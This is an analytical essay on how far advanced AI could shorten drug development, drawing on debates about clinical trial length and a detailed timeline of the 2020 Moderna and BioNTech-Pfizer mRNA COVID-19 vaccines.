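Teslo argues that optimists confuse a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. She is responding to Amodei's February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and quotes Amodei as speculating that trials might take one year. In the published transcript, Patel says "suppose it takes a year", and Amodei says that trials will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". The figure is still close to Amodei's view, since his essay gives about a year from start to finish for a drug that works very well, based on the COVID-19 vaccines. He thinks regulators should arguably have approved those vaccines in about two months.

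In the loop model, a higher chance of success means fewer rounds. Teslo is right that greater confidence in a drug does not by itself shorten the remaining rounds.

But Amodei also has an argument about trial length. He thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to tell a small benefit from chance. A standard formula for event-driven trials shows how much this matters. With two groups of equal size, the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance and a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of outcomes needed is roughly

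42 / (ln h)²

where h is the rate of bad outcomes among treated patients divided by the rate in the control group. A drug that cuts the rate by a fifth (h = 0.8) needs about 840 outcomes, while a drug that halves it (h = 0.5) needs fewer than 90. If both trials have the same number of participants, the trial of the better drug will collect its outcomes in roughly an eighth of the time.

A much better drug can therefore have a much shorter trial, so Teslo separates quality from speed too sharply. But a larger effect shortens only the wait for evidence of benefit. Detecting slow or uncommon harms still requires long follow-up and many participants. Amodei also does not show that most diseases have a treatment with a very large effect for AI to find.

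Teslo also objects that AI needs trials to design better drugs. Developers train most of their models on data from cells and animals, which only partly resemble people. She thinks the missing human data should come especially from small, early trials. If researchers need many more of these trials to make their models accurate, the models cannot improve faster than the trials deliver results.

Amodei's best reply is that AI could help biologists develop cell and animal experiments, or simulations, that predict human results more accurately. Researchers could check these against drugs that have already succeeded or failed in people, without waiting for new trials. This seems plausible for drugs that resemble earlier ones. But if a drug acts on the body in a new way, there may be few past results to check against, so Teslo's objection is much stronger.

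Slow trials also affect which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found 112 percent more private investment in blood cancers than in solid tumours. Regulators accepted surrogate endpoints in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours, and the study attributed the difference in investment to the time needed to reach the market. The small number of new osteoporosis drugs suggests that even a reliable animal model may not be enough to attract investors. AI could therefore design good treatments that nobody pays to test.

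### Average progress across fields

In their forecast, MacAskill and Moorhouse try to account for the slowdown from experiments. They estimate that total research effort would have to rise 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress in that time. This already allows for ideas becoming harder to find and for diminishing returns when more researchers work in parallel. They round the figure up to about 1,000-fold, then multiply it by ten to allow for experiments and equipment, which gives 10,000-fold. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, so they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

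The tenfold allowance is an assumption, and it makes sense only if enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. When thinking and experiments are strong complements, as in the weak-link models, no amount of thinking is enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that if experiments were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to designing the most useful ones and analysing the results. People would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories. Both would help, but we still don't know whether the right allowance is ten, a thousand, or more than any increase in thinking could cover.

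MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that the slowest field does not limit average progress. If nine of ten equally important fields advance eleven times as fast as before and the tenth, medicine, does not speed up, the average speed-up is still tenfold. They accept that there could be a century of progress in a decade with no progress in medicine, although they expect slower fields to benefit from theory, simulation and old data.

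This average is not much use to someone waiting for a cancer drug. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that measures such as economic growth may be a poor guide to when a particular technology will arrive, and that almost nobody has estimated how hard specific technologies would be for advanced AI to develop. It proposes choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating how long development would take. It defends this kind of forecasting with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who correctly calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, although no rocket reached space for another 41 years.

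### Organisations and rules

Sometimes a test is ready to run but an organisation delays it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capabilities. They criticise people who assume that superintelligence will remove these obstacles, as well as people who point out that clinical trials take years and stop there. In their view, finding a bottleneck should lead to further questions, such as what prevents companies from testing drugs in computer simulations and how regulators might change their procedures.

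In loop-model terms, they mostly address the institutional part of testing time. AI can help with some of it, and Teslo mentions drafting submissions, choosing trial sites and matching patients to trials. She thinks these gains will be small without regulatory reform, because a form written in an hour instead of a week may still wait months for a decision.

Amodei shares some of this concern. He told Patel that he expects AI to discover drugs faster than the approval process can handle, and he wants regulators to prepare for drugs whose benefits are much clearer than today's. But he is less worried than Kapoor and colleagues about the eventual outcome in rich countries. He argues that when a product is clearly the best available and could make a lot of money, regulators find it hard to hold it back.

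That may be true of a drug already shown to work, but no one can use the same money to show in advance that a drug works. Kapoor and colleagues do not estimate how much of a trial's length comes from organisations and how much from biology. If most of it comes from organisations, governments and companies could make trials much shorter without any advance in AI, but if most of it comes from biology, even excellent organisations could save only a little time.

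## What was ready for an mRNA vaccine before January 2020

Researchers could design a COVID-19 mRNA vaccine in about two days because they had already worked out nearly everything except the new virus's genetic sequence. They knew which viral protein to use and how to hold it in the right shape. They could make mRNA that the body tolerates and wrap it in particles that carry it into cells. This preparation took decades, and most of the people who did it were working on other diseases. Some of that time went to experiments that had to be done one after another, and some was lost because few people wanted to fund the idea. Better reasoning might have prevented much of the funding delay, but it could have saved less of the time spent on experiments.

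### How an mRNA vaccine works

A cell makes a protein by copying a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA (mRNA), a short-lived molecule that carries the instructions from the nucleus to the ribosomes, which assemble the protein. An mRNA vaccine gives cells extra mRNA, which in the COVID-19 vaccines carries instructions for the spike, the protein the coronavirus uses to attach to and enter cells. Cells that take up the vaccine make spikes and display them on their surface. The mRNA usually breaks down within days. The immune system responds to the spikes with antibodies, which can stop the virus from entering cells, and with T cells, some of which kill infected cells. The vaccine cannot cause an infection, because it contains instructions for only one of the virus's proteins.

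This makes mRNA a vaccine platform, meaning that a manufacturer can target a different virus by changing the sequence while keeping most of the production process. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*, write that it typically takes more than a year to prepare the cell lines and clinical-grade protein for a protein vaccine, but only weeks to manufacture a DNA or RNA vaccine.

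By the mid-1980s biologists could make large amounts of mRNA without using cells. In 1990 a team injected mRNA into the muscles of mice, which then produced the protein it encoded, and in 1993 another team used mRNA to make mice produce T cells against an influenza protein. Most researchers still preferred DNA vaccines because DNA is more stable, according to *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications* (2023), the Nobel Prize's explanation of its award to the biochemist Katalin Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman. DNA vaccines worked in small animals but disappointed in people, probably because the DNA has to reach the cell's nucleus. mRNA only has to get inside the cell, but it breaks down easily and the immune system reacts strongly to it.

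### Modified nucleosides

RNA is built from four nucleosides, one of which is uridine. When Karikó and Weissman added synthetic mRNA to dendritic cells, which detect infections and alert the immune system, the cells reacted as they would to a germ. The two researchers at first saw this as an advantage, since a vaccine has to alert the immune system. But the reaction also causes inflammation and makes cells produce less of the protein that the mRNA encodes.

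In *Suppression of RNA Recognition by Toll-like Receptors* (2005), Karikó, Buckstein and colleagues looked for the cause by adding RNA from different sources to human dendritic cells and measuring an inflammatory signal. Bacterial RNA provoked a strong response, while most mammalian RNA provoked little. Mammalian cells chemically modify many of the nucleosides in their RNA after making it, and bacteria modify far fewer, so the team suspected that the modifications mark RNA as the body's own.

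To test this, they made RNA with modified nucleosides. Each of the five modifications they tried stopped the RNA from activating two of the three immune receptors tested, and two also prevented activation of the third. In dendritic cells taken directly from blood, only modified versions of uridine, including pseudouridine, worked. Medical uses appear only in the last line of the paper's discussion.

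In 2008 Karikó and Weissman showed that pseudouridine also makes mRNA more stable and lets cells make more protein from it. Moderna and BioNTech both replaced every uridine in their COVID-19 vaccines with a close relative of pseudouridine. CureVac's COVID-19 vaccine, which used ordinary uridine, was only 48 percent effective in its 2021 trial, although its lower dose and newer variants of the virus may partly explain the result.

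### Lipid nanoparticles

mRNA needs a container, because enzymes in the body quickly destroy it and because its negative charge makes it hard to get through a cell's membrane. In 1978 researchers carried mRNA into cells inside liposomes, tiny bubbles of fat. The chemist Philip Felgner later made a lipid (a fatty molecule) with a permanent positive charge, which held the mRNA better but had side effects in living animals.

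Pieter Cullis and his group at the University of British Columbia developed ionizable lipids, whose charge depends on acidity. They are positively charged in an acidic solution, where they bind to mRNA, and neutral in the blood, which makes them less toxic. A cell that swallows a particle of these lipids and mRNA encloses it in an acidic compartment, where the lipids become charged again and help the mRNA escape. The particle also contains cholesterol and a helper lipid, which make it rigid and help it bind to the cell, and has a coating of polyethylene glycol, which stops the body from clearing it too quickly (Lopez-Cantu, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *From Bench to the Clinic*).

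Several companies then screened large numbers of ionizable lipids for better ones. Much of this work was for drugs made of short RNA molecules that switch genes off. The FDA approved the first of these, patisiran, in 2018, after a trial that followed patients for 18 months. Regulators therefore had long-term human data on a similar lipid particle before the pandemic, although the COVID-19 vaccines used newer lipids.

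### Holding the spike in shape

Before the virus enters a cell, its spike is in the prefusion shape. The spike then springs into a different shape, which pulls the virus and the cell together. The antibodies that best block infection mostly recognise the prefusion shape, so if the spike in a vaccine changes shape too early, the immune system can end up making antibodies that block infection less well.

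Researchers learned how to prevent this by studying respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of severe lung infections in infants. In a 1966 trial of an RSV vaccine, vaccinated infants became sicker than other infants when they caught the virus. In 2013 scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) worked out the prefusion structure of the RSV protein that corresponds to the spike and engineered a version that stays in that shape. Barney Graham of the NIH, Jason McLellan and others then published the prefusion structure of the spike from HKU1, a coronavirus that causes colds, in 2016.

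By 2017, researchers had found that changing two neighbouring amino acids to proline held the spike of MERS, a deadly coronavirus, in its prefusion shape, the shape it has before it fuses with a cell. Proline is stiff, so it keeps that part of the spike from straightening into the long helix that forms during fusion. The same change worked for the coronavirus HKU1 and the virus that causes SARS.

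Corbett and colleagues tested an mRNA vaccine with this change against MERS. They vaccinated mice twice, three weeks apart, then infected them with a lethal dose of the virus four weeks later. The two higher vaccine doses protected the mice. Mice that received the lowest dose lost some weight but recovered fully, and they showed no sign of the worsened illness seen with the old RSV vaccine.

In January 2020 researchers made the same two changes to the new virus's spike without further experiments. They could substitute reasoning for a test only because they had already tested the changes on three related viruses. Both leading mRNA vaccines use these changes, according to the review *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens*. The changes were probably helpful but not essential, since AstraZeneca's vaccine, which used a different platform, lacked them and was still about 70 percent effective in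 its first trials.

### Human trials before the pandemic

In 2013, CureVac began the first human trial of an mRNA vaccine against an infectious disease, according to *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023). The vaccine was for rabies and used neither modified nucleosides nor lipid nanoparticles. It produced useful antibodies when given with a needle-free injector, but hardly any when given with an ordinary needle.

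Moderna began testing a vaccine against H10N8, a bird flu, in late 2015, and later tested one against another bird flu, H7N9. The two trials enrolled 357 adults. Everyone who received two 100-microgram doses of the H10N8 vaccine reached an antibody level that researchers associate with protection against flu, and nobody had a serious side effect that the researchers attributed to either vaccine. But the two vaccines needed different doses. At 25 micrograms, about 96 percent of people reached that antibody level with the H7N9 vaccine and only about a third with the H10N8 vaccine. The trials therefore gave researchers a sensible range of doses to try for a new virus, but not the specific dose to choose.

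Moderna's first Zika vaccine protected mice but produced weak antibody responses in people. The company redesigned it and began testing the new version in 2019, about two and a half years after the first trial started. Even after the mouse experiments, the company still needed this full round of human testing and redesign.

Moderna's vaccine against cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can harm babies before birth, combined six mRNAs in one injection. In 2019 the company reported that the vaccine produced more antibodies than natural infection does. The vaccine failed its phase 3 trial in 2025, so even these antibody levels were a poor guide to protection.

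By 2020, trials in hundreds of people had given researchers good evidence that mRNA vaccines could safely produce antibodies. Researchers did not know whether any of these vaccines prevented disease, because no phase 3 trial had tested one. The trials were also far too small to reveal a side effect that occurs in one person in ten thousand.

The trials also gave Moderna practice at manufacturing. Moderna opened its plant in Norwood, Massachusetts, in 2018, according to the *Moderna Timeline* published by Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm that founded the company. The plant could make vaccines for several diseases, but Moderna had never produced close to the quantities a pandemic requires.

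Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compared Moderna and BioNTech with a Japanese company that failed to develop an mRNA vaccine quickly. He concluded that years of technical research and trials in other diseases had prepared the two successful companies. With only three companies, it is hard to separate the effect of this experience from that of other advantages, including government support, which he also thought important.

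### The planned response exercise

The NIH and Moderna had been planning an exercise to see how fast they could take a vaccine from a viral sequence to a phase 1 trial. They intended to use Nipah, a dangerous virus that spreads to people from bats, but the COVID-19 outbreak changed the plan. Boston magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna's Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that in early January, Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, emailed Graham about the unexplained pneumonia in China. Graham replied that if a coronavirus was responsible, "we know what to do and have proven mRNA is effective".

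"Proven" was too strong, since the evidence consisted of animal experiments and antibody measurements, but Graham was right that they knew what to do. On 10 January he asked Hamilton Bennett, who ran Moderna's vaccine programmes, whether the company would use the new virus for a timed test. She agreed to start as soon as the sequence was public. Bennett had managed the Zika programme, which produced a vaccine in 10 months, a company record. The two organisations had worked together for several years, so neither had to find and get to know a new partner during an emergency.

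### Spending before the pandemic

Lalani and colleagues estimate that the US government spent $337 million (in 2022 dollars) on research and development directly related to the mRNA vaccines between 1985 and 2019. About $116 million came from the NIH, $72 million from the Department of Defense and $148 million from BARDA, the federal agency that funds preparations for health emergencies. BARDA's money was for Moderna's Zika vaccine. The total averages less than $10 million a year, and the NIH's share averages just over $3 million.

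To reach this estimate, they identified the scientists behind the main inventions and found 34 NIH grants that those scientists had received for closely related work. They think the estimate is probably much lower than what the US government spent, because they left out a further $5.9 billion in NIH grants that were only indirectly related and could not include National Science Foundation funding. The estimate also does not cover spending by other governments, companies or foundations. They also cite a broader study that put the NIH's spending on mRNA vaccines alone at $943 million. The total depends heavily on how closely a grant has to be connected to the final product. For example, according to one study, much of the groundwork for the COVID-19 vaccines came from $15 billion of spending on HIV vaccines, which has not yet produced one.

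Private investment was larger by 2020. Moderna raised $450 million in 2015 and just over $600 million when it sold shares to the public in 2018. The National Academies' *Protecting Human Health through Biotechnology Breakthroughs and Platforms* (2021) puts spending at more than $2 billion by early 2020, before regulators had approved any mRNA medicine.

### Why the preparation took so long

Modifying the nucleosides in mRNA is the clearest example of an idea that could have come sooner. Biochemists discovered pseudouridine, a modified nucleoside, in 1951, and by the mid-1980s they could make mRNA with a chosen sequence. Most of the cell experiments in the 2005 paper took less than a day each. Karikó and colleagues note that scientists had known for decades that RNA can provoke the immune system, yet nobody had tested whether modifying the RNA changed that response.

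They had clues that earlier researchers lacked. In 2000 another team found that an immune receptor recognises bacterial DNA by its lack of a chemical modification, and researchers identified the matching receptors for RNA over the next few years. But someone could have tried modified nucleosides without knowing about the receptors, and a better reasoner might well have done so ten years earlier. This is stronger support than Amodei's own example, CRISPR, for his view that many biological discoveries come later than they could.

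The discovery attracted little attention at the time. Tim Hwang describes the obstacles in *Progress Deferred*, a report for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The NIH and other funders turned down Karikó and Weissman's proposals, and leading journals rejected the 2005 paper as an incremental improvement. The University of Pennsylvania, which owned the patents, asked more for them than the pair's start-up could pay, and the start-up closed in 2009.

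Even specialists missed the paper. In 2007 and 2008 Luigi Warren, a Harvard researcher, was struggling with the same immune reaction and had almost given up when a scientist from a nearby laboratory mentioned Karikó and Weissman's solution. Warren's project later became the basis for Moderna. Today's AI systems could probably have found the paper for him in minutes, and this is the kind of delay they seem best able to remove.

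It is less clear that more intelligence would have persuaded the funders. Hwang accepts that their scepticism was reasonable given what they knew. DNA vaccines had disappointed, and in 2007 Merck's HIV vaccine, which used a modified virus to deliver genes, failed in people after promising results in monkeys. A very capable AI system reading the same evidence might have rated mRNA's chances higher, but it could not have been confident without human trials. Its best advice would probably have been to pay for some small trials, which is close to Hwang's recommendation that funders make more unconventional bets.

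Hwang goes further and argues that money was the main obstacle all along, because many problems of design and manufacturing disappeared within months once Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines, provided enough of it. That does not follow, because the scientists of 2020 started with stabilised spikes, tested lipids and the results of several human trials, none of which existed in 2005. According to Lalani and colleagues, of the money the US spent on the vaccines during the pandemic, 92 percent went on doses, most of the rest on trials, and very little on basic research.

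Moderna's history also suggests that money alone was not enough. By 2013 it had a $240 million partnership with AstraZeneca, and it was well funded for most of the next seven years. But in January 2020 it still had no vaccine on the market and hoped to bring out its first within a few years. Part of the reason is that it spent much of its money on other kinds of medicine. Most of the rest is that each vaccine had to be tested in animals and then in people, and the Zika vaccine had to go through both stages twice.

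Chemists, immunologists and structural biologists worked in parallel on different components, so an earlier discovery in one field would have helped only if the others had also advanced. If Karikó and Weissman had found their solution in 1995, they would still have needed better lipids. The coronavirus team needed both the RSV results and electron microscopes sharp enough to determine the shape of the spike. The microscopes became that sharp only around 2013, when better detectors arrived.

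If investors had backed the 2005 discovery immediately instead of waiting until about 2013, the platform might have reached its January 2020 state several years sooner. The gain would probably have been less than the full eight years, because the platform also depended on better lipids, which Moderna was still developing after it turned to vaccines in 2013. More money would have sped up some of that work too, since chemists can screen many lipids at once.

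Investors also had reason to wait because vaccines rarely make much money. Hwang cites estimates that a vaccine costs $200 million to $900 million to develop and that only 6 to 11 percent of candidates succeed in trials. An outbreak may also end before the vaccine is ready, as happened to Merck with Ebola. AI could reduce the cost and the risk of failure, but someone would still have to promise to buy the vaccine, which governments could have done at any time without AI.

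People can also easily overestimate the harm of neglecting research when they look at an idea that worked. In 2005 funders were choosing among many unproven approaches, and several that received far more money than mRNA, including most HIV vaccines, failed. A system that could have picked out mRNA in advance would have been extremely valuable, but nobody can tell from this one success how often its choices would have been right.

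If the mRNA platform had been ready five years earlier, companies might have entered 2020 with an approved mRNA vaccine against another disease, large factories, and safety data from millions of people. They would still have had to give the new vaccine to volunteers and wait to see who caught COVID-19.

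## From genetic sequence to emergency authorization in 2020

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and the FDA authorized Moderna's vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, 342 days later. Designing the vaccine took two of those days. Moderna and the NIH spent nearly all the rest making it, giving it to volunteers and waiting for results.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
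|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 January to 13 January | 2 |
| Making and checking the first batch, and getting permission to test it on people | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Phase 1, phase 2 and preparing for phase 3 | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Phase 3, up to the request for authorization | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |
| Total | 11 January to 18 December | 342 |

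The date of the sequence comes from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Navigating the World that COVID-19 Made*, and the dates of the design and the first injection come from Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020). *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults*, a later paper on the phase 3 trial, confirms that the trial began on 27 July. The last two dates are in FDA documents. Corbett and colleagues count from 10 January instead, because it was still evening in the United States when the sequence appeared. Moderna finished enrolling phase 3 volunteers on 22 October, which the Johns Hopkins timeline gives as the start of the trial.

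### The first batch

The design took less than two days. The sequence came out on a weekend, and Moderna's scientists started on it early on Monday 13 January, according to Boston magazine. Researchers had already made the two proline changes to the spike on a computer within 24 hours of the sequence's release.

Moderna finished the first batch for human use on 7 February, 25 days after settling the design. It spent another 17 days on laboratory checks before shipping the batch to the NIH on 24 February. The first volunteer received an injection 21 days later, after the FDA had accepted the application to begin a trial. CEPI, an international fund for vaccines against epidemic diseases, paid for the batch, according to the industry news site Clinical Trials Arena.

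Researchers tested the vaccine in animals while Moderna was making the batch for humans. The first doses for mice arrived 25 days after the sequence, and 15 days later researchers had confirmed that the mice were making antibodies. To test whether the vaccine protected them, the team had to give two injections three weeks apart, wait another five weeks, and then infect the mice. The earliest they could have done this was the end of March, two weeks after the first human injection. They could safely postpone this test because similar mRNA vaccines had already been through human trials and a nearly identical design had protected mice against MERS.

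### Phases 1 and 2

The phase 1 trial enrolled 45 healthy adults aged 18 to 55 in Seattle and Atlanta. Three groups of 15 received doses of 25, 100 or 250 micrograms, with a second injection planned 28 days after the first. Some steps had to happen in sequence. Four people in each of the two lower-dose groups received the vaccine before the rest of their group, and nobody received 250 micrograms until everyone on the lower doses had passed their eighth day in the trial.

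All the volunteers had antibodies against the spike within two weeks of the first injection. Fewer than half had antibodies that could block the virus in a laboratory test before the second injection, but everyone tested had them afterward. People therefore seemed to need two doses, which added four weeks to every later trial. The highest dose caused more side effects, and three of the 14 people who received it twice reported a severe reaction.

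Moderna's *mRNA-1273 Sponsor Briefing Document* (2020), written for the FDA's outside advisers, explains why the company chose a dose of 100 micrograms. That dose produced about as much blocking antibody as 250 micrograms, with fewer side effects, and more antibody than 25 micrograms. Researchers added a 50-microgram group only after Moderna had made this choice. Two weeks after the second injection, that group's average level of blocking antibody was almost the same as at 100 micrograms (351 versus 360).

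The groups had about 15 people each, so this does not show that the smaller dose would have protected people equally well. If the smaller dose had worked as well, the same quantity of mRNA would have vaccinated twice as many people. Moderna had expected to use 50 micrograms when it announced a goal of making up to a billion doses a year. Choosing the dose before these results arrived may have saved weeks of testing but reduced the supply.

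Moderna applied to the FDA on 27 April to start phase 2, while some phase 1 volunteers were still waiting for their second injection. Phase 2 began on 29 May and compared 50 micrograms, 100 micrograms and a placebo in 600 adults. Moderna also extended phase 1 to older people, which brought that trial to 120 participants.

Before phase 3 could start, Moderna needed safety and antibody results from phase 1 after two 100-microgram doses, a safety report from phase 2, and animal evidence that the vaccine protected against infection and did not make the disease worse, according to slides it showed to government vaccine advisers in August (Moderna, 2020). The last of the original 45 phase 1 volunteers joined on 14 April, so their blood test two weeks after the second injection fell in late May. Phase 3 started two months later. In the meantime, Moderna was collecting the phase 2 safety data, agreeing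 the trial's design with government agencies and preparing 99 trial sites, so the delay had both biological and institutional causes.

### Phase 3 and the FDA's review

The phase 3 trial randomly assigned about 30,000 adults to receive two injections, 28 days apart, of either the vaccine or a saltwater placebo. The endpoint was COVID-19 with symptoms, confirmed by a laboratory test, at least 14 days after the second injection. A case could therefore count only if it occurred at least 42 days after the volunteer joined. Volunteers joined between 27 July and 23 October, according to Medical Xpress (2020). The first volunteers' cases could count from 7 September, while anyone who joined after about 10 October was too late to add a case to the main result.

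The trial was event-driven, meaning that the number of COVID-19 cases determined when Moderna would analyze the results. Moderna planned its main analysis for 151 cases, with earlier ones at 53 and 106. There was only one early analysis, which used data up to 7 November and included 95 cases, 5 in the vaccine group and 90 in the placebo group. Two weeks later the total had reached 196, with 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group. The vaccine had therefore reduced the rate of illness by 94.1 percent, with a margin of error from 89.3 to 96.8 percent. All 30 severe cases in the second analysis were in the placebo group, although researchers later confirmed one in the vaccine group.

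These figures come from the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020). The FDA had asked for efficacy of at least 50 percent, with the lower end of the margin of error above 30 percent, and the vaccine easily met both requirements at the early look at the data.

On 7 November, Moderna did not yet have the two-month median follow-up that the FDA wanted, since half the participants were less than seven weeks past their second injection. The agency reasoned that side effects caused by a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, and that two months was the shortest period that could give some confidence that protection would last. Moderna applied on 30 November and sent data with a median follow-up of nine weeks on 7 December. Even if people in the placebo group had caught COVID-19 much faster, Moderna would still have had to wait for most of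 this follow-up.

The FDA's outside advisers voted 20 to 0 on 17 December, with one abstention, that the benefits of Moderna's vaccine outweighed its risks (Mezher, 2020, *FDA issues EUA for Moderna COVID vaccine*). The agency authorized the vaccine for emergency use the next day.

### BioNTech and Pfizer

The German company BioNTech and its American partner Pfizer developed the other leading mRNA vaccine on a similar schedule.

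| Milestone | Moderna | BioNTech-Pfizer |
|---|---|---|
| First human trial begins | 16 March 2020 | 23 April 2020 |
| Phase 3 begins | 27 July 2020 | 27 July 2020 |
| Request for US emergency authorization | 30 November 2020 | 20 November 2020 |
| US emergency authorization | 18 December 2020 | 11 December 2020 |
| Full US approval | 31 January 2022 | 23 August 2021 |

Moderna began testing its vaccine in people 38 days before BioNTech, but both began phase 3 on the same day, and BioNTech and Pfizer obtained US authorization a week before Moderna. The United Kingdom had already authorized the BioNTech-Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence appeared.

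BioNTech and Pfizer's trial required a shorter wait than Moderna's. They gave the second injection after 21 days instead of 28, and counted cases from 7 days after it instead of 14. An illness could therefore count from 28 days after the first injection, two weeks sooner. Their trial was also larger, with about 44,000 people. Eight people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with COVID-19, an efficacy of 95 percent, according to the review *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*.

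The companies also combined trial phases, running a phase 1/2 trial and then a phase 2/3 trial. They tested several plausible versions of the vaccine in people and did not choose between the two leading ones until July. Both produced strong antibody responses in the trial, but they chose the one that caused fewer side effects, especially in older people.

Full approval took much longer than emergency authorization, partly because the FDA wanted longer follow-up. Moderna's vaccine was still 93.2 percent effective at the end of the placebo-controlled part of its trial, according to *COVID-19 Resources*, Moderna's list of its publications. The same list includes a study of 252 million recipients that found heart inflammation was more common than expected in males aged 18 to 24. A trial with 15,000 vaccinated people was too small to detect such a rare harm reliably, so researchers learned some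 things about safety only after the vaccine was in wide use.

### What an instant design would have saved

Amdahl's law gives a very small speed-up if the project is timed from the release of the sequence. Design took 2 of the 342 days, so an instant design would have made the project 0.6 percent faster. If AI had also made the FDA's review instant, the project would have taken 322 days and been about 6 percent faster. Even that overstates the possible gain, because Moderna sent some of the data in the middle of the review.

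By January 2020 researchers had already done most of the thinking behind the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines. They had found how to hold a coronavirus spike protein in shape by 2017, and counting from that year, the project took about four years. Counting from 2005, when Karikó and Weissman published their work on modified nucleosides, it took almost 16 years, and 2020 was only about 6 percent of the total.

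Nobody has measured how much of this earlier time was spent on thinking and how much on experiments, manufacturing and waiting for money, so the table below shows how much faster the whole project would have been if better thinking had removed the two design days and various shares of the time before the sequence appeared. The table uses two alternative start dates, 1 January 2005 and 1 January 2017.

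| Clock starts | Total days | No earlier time removed | A quarter removed | Half removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (sequence) | 342 | 1.006 | 1.006 | 1.006 | 1.006 |
| 2017 | 1,447 | 1.001 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 4.3 |
| 2005 | 5,830 | 1.0003 | 1.31 | 1.89 | 17 |

The last column is an upper limit that no one could have reached, because much of the earlier work was testing lipids, vaccinating mice and running human trials. For more realistic shares of time that better thinking could have removed, counting from 2017 or from 2005 makes little difference. The size of the share matters much more. For example, if funders had recognised the value of the 2005 discovery at once and this had saved five years, the project would have been about 1.5 times as fast.

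Different starting dates are also useful for different questions. Saving five years before 2020 would not have produced a COVID-19 vaccine five years sooner, because nobody could have designed one before the virus appeared. Once the outbreak began, a faster design could have saved at most two days.

For most diseases, the longer timeline is more relevant. People with cancer or Alzheimer's disease are already ill while researchers look for a target and try to make a suitable molecule, so saving time at those stages can make a treatment available sooner. The 0.6 percent figure is good evidence that better design alone saves little time when the underlying technology is ready and most of the remaining work is testing, but it does not show that better thinking would have little effect on drug development in general.

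The share of time that faster design could have saved also depends on the end date. Moderna's vaccine received full approval 751 days after the sequence appeared, and an instant design would have saved less than 0.3 percent of that time.

### What shortened the calendar

Overlapping the trial phases probably saved the most time. The phase 1 plan for Moderna's vaccine included blood tests until a year after the second injection, so the original volunteers would not finish until May 2021. Companies often overlap phases, but Moderna overlapped them far more than usual. All three of its trials were still running when the FDA authorized the vaccine.

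Moderna also prepared to make the vaccine in large quantities before anyone knew whether it worked. On 16 April, a month into phase 1, BARDA awarded Moderna up to $483 million for development and production. BARDA's director, Rick Bright, said that preparing for late-stage trials and large-scale production during phase 1 "could shave months off development". On 1 May Moderna announced an agreement with Lonza, a Swiss manufacturer, and later hired Catalent to fill vials. Moderna expected this network to produce 500 million to a billion doses a year from 2021.

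If the vaccine had failed, much of this spending would have been wasted. Companies normally avoid this risk by waiting for trial results before they expand production. In the pandemic, governments had good reason to pay for early production, since a few months' delay would have done far more harm, through deaths and lost income, than paying for a factory that made a useless vaccine.

The US government organised most of its support through Operation Warp Speed, which it launched in May 2020. The health and defence departments ran the programme and aimed to deliver 300 million vaccine doses, the first by January 2021. It backed several kinds of vaccine because officials did not know which would work. It paid for trials and factories, helped design Moderna's phase 3 trial, and promised to buy doses. By the day of authorization, the government had ordered 200 million doses from Moderna, with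 an option to buy 300 million more (Moderna, 2020).

Early production sped up vaccination more than it sped up authorization. To get authorization, Moderna needed enough vaccine for its trials and enough manufacturing data to satisfy the FDA, but not millions of spare doses. The spare doses allowed vaccination to proceed faster afterwards, and Moderna expected to deliver about 20 million by the end of December, less than two weeks after authorization. If it had waited until November to expand its factories, the 342 days from sequence to authorization would have been almost the same, but most people would have waited much longer for a vaccine.

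Unlike Moderna, Pfizer took no money from Operation Warp Speed to develop its vaccine. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorized them, and Pfizer finished slightly ahead of Moderna. This suggests that a promise to buy can be enough for a company that can afford its own trials and factories. Moderna had never sold a product and could not have taken the same risk so easily.

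The FDA's review was quick partly because the agency had been reading the evidence for months. In this rolling review, Moderna sent data from animal and human studies as they became available. On 12 May the FDA also gave the vaccine Fast Track status, which allows more frequent meetings and lets a company submit a licence application in parts. Reviewers did much of their work while the trials were running, so the 18 days in the table don't include it.

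The spread of the virus also helped researchers. Moderna recruited people likely to be exposed to it. About 82 percent of participants had jobs that put them at risk, and a quarter were health workers. Cases in the trial doubled in two weeks because infections rose steeply across the United States in the autumn. A vaccine trial in a small or fading outbreak might have taken far longer, regardless of funding.

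### What experts expected in early 2020

Most experts expected a vaccine to take longer than it did. In February 2020 the head of the World Health Organization, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the first vaccine could be ready in 18 months, which would have been August 2021. In March Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious disease institute, estimated 12 to 18 months. His lower estimate was only about three months too long, but many people thought it was too optimistic.

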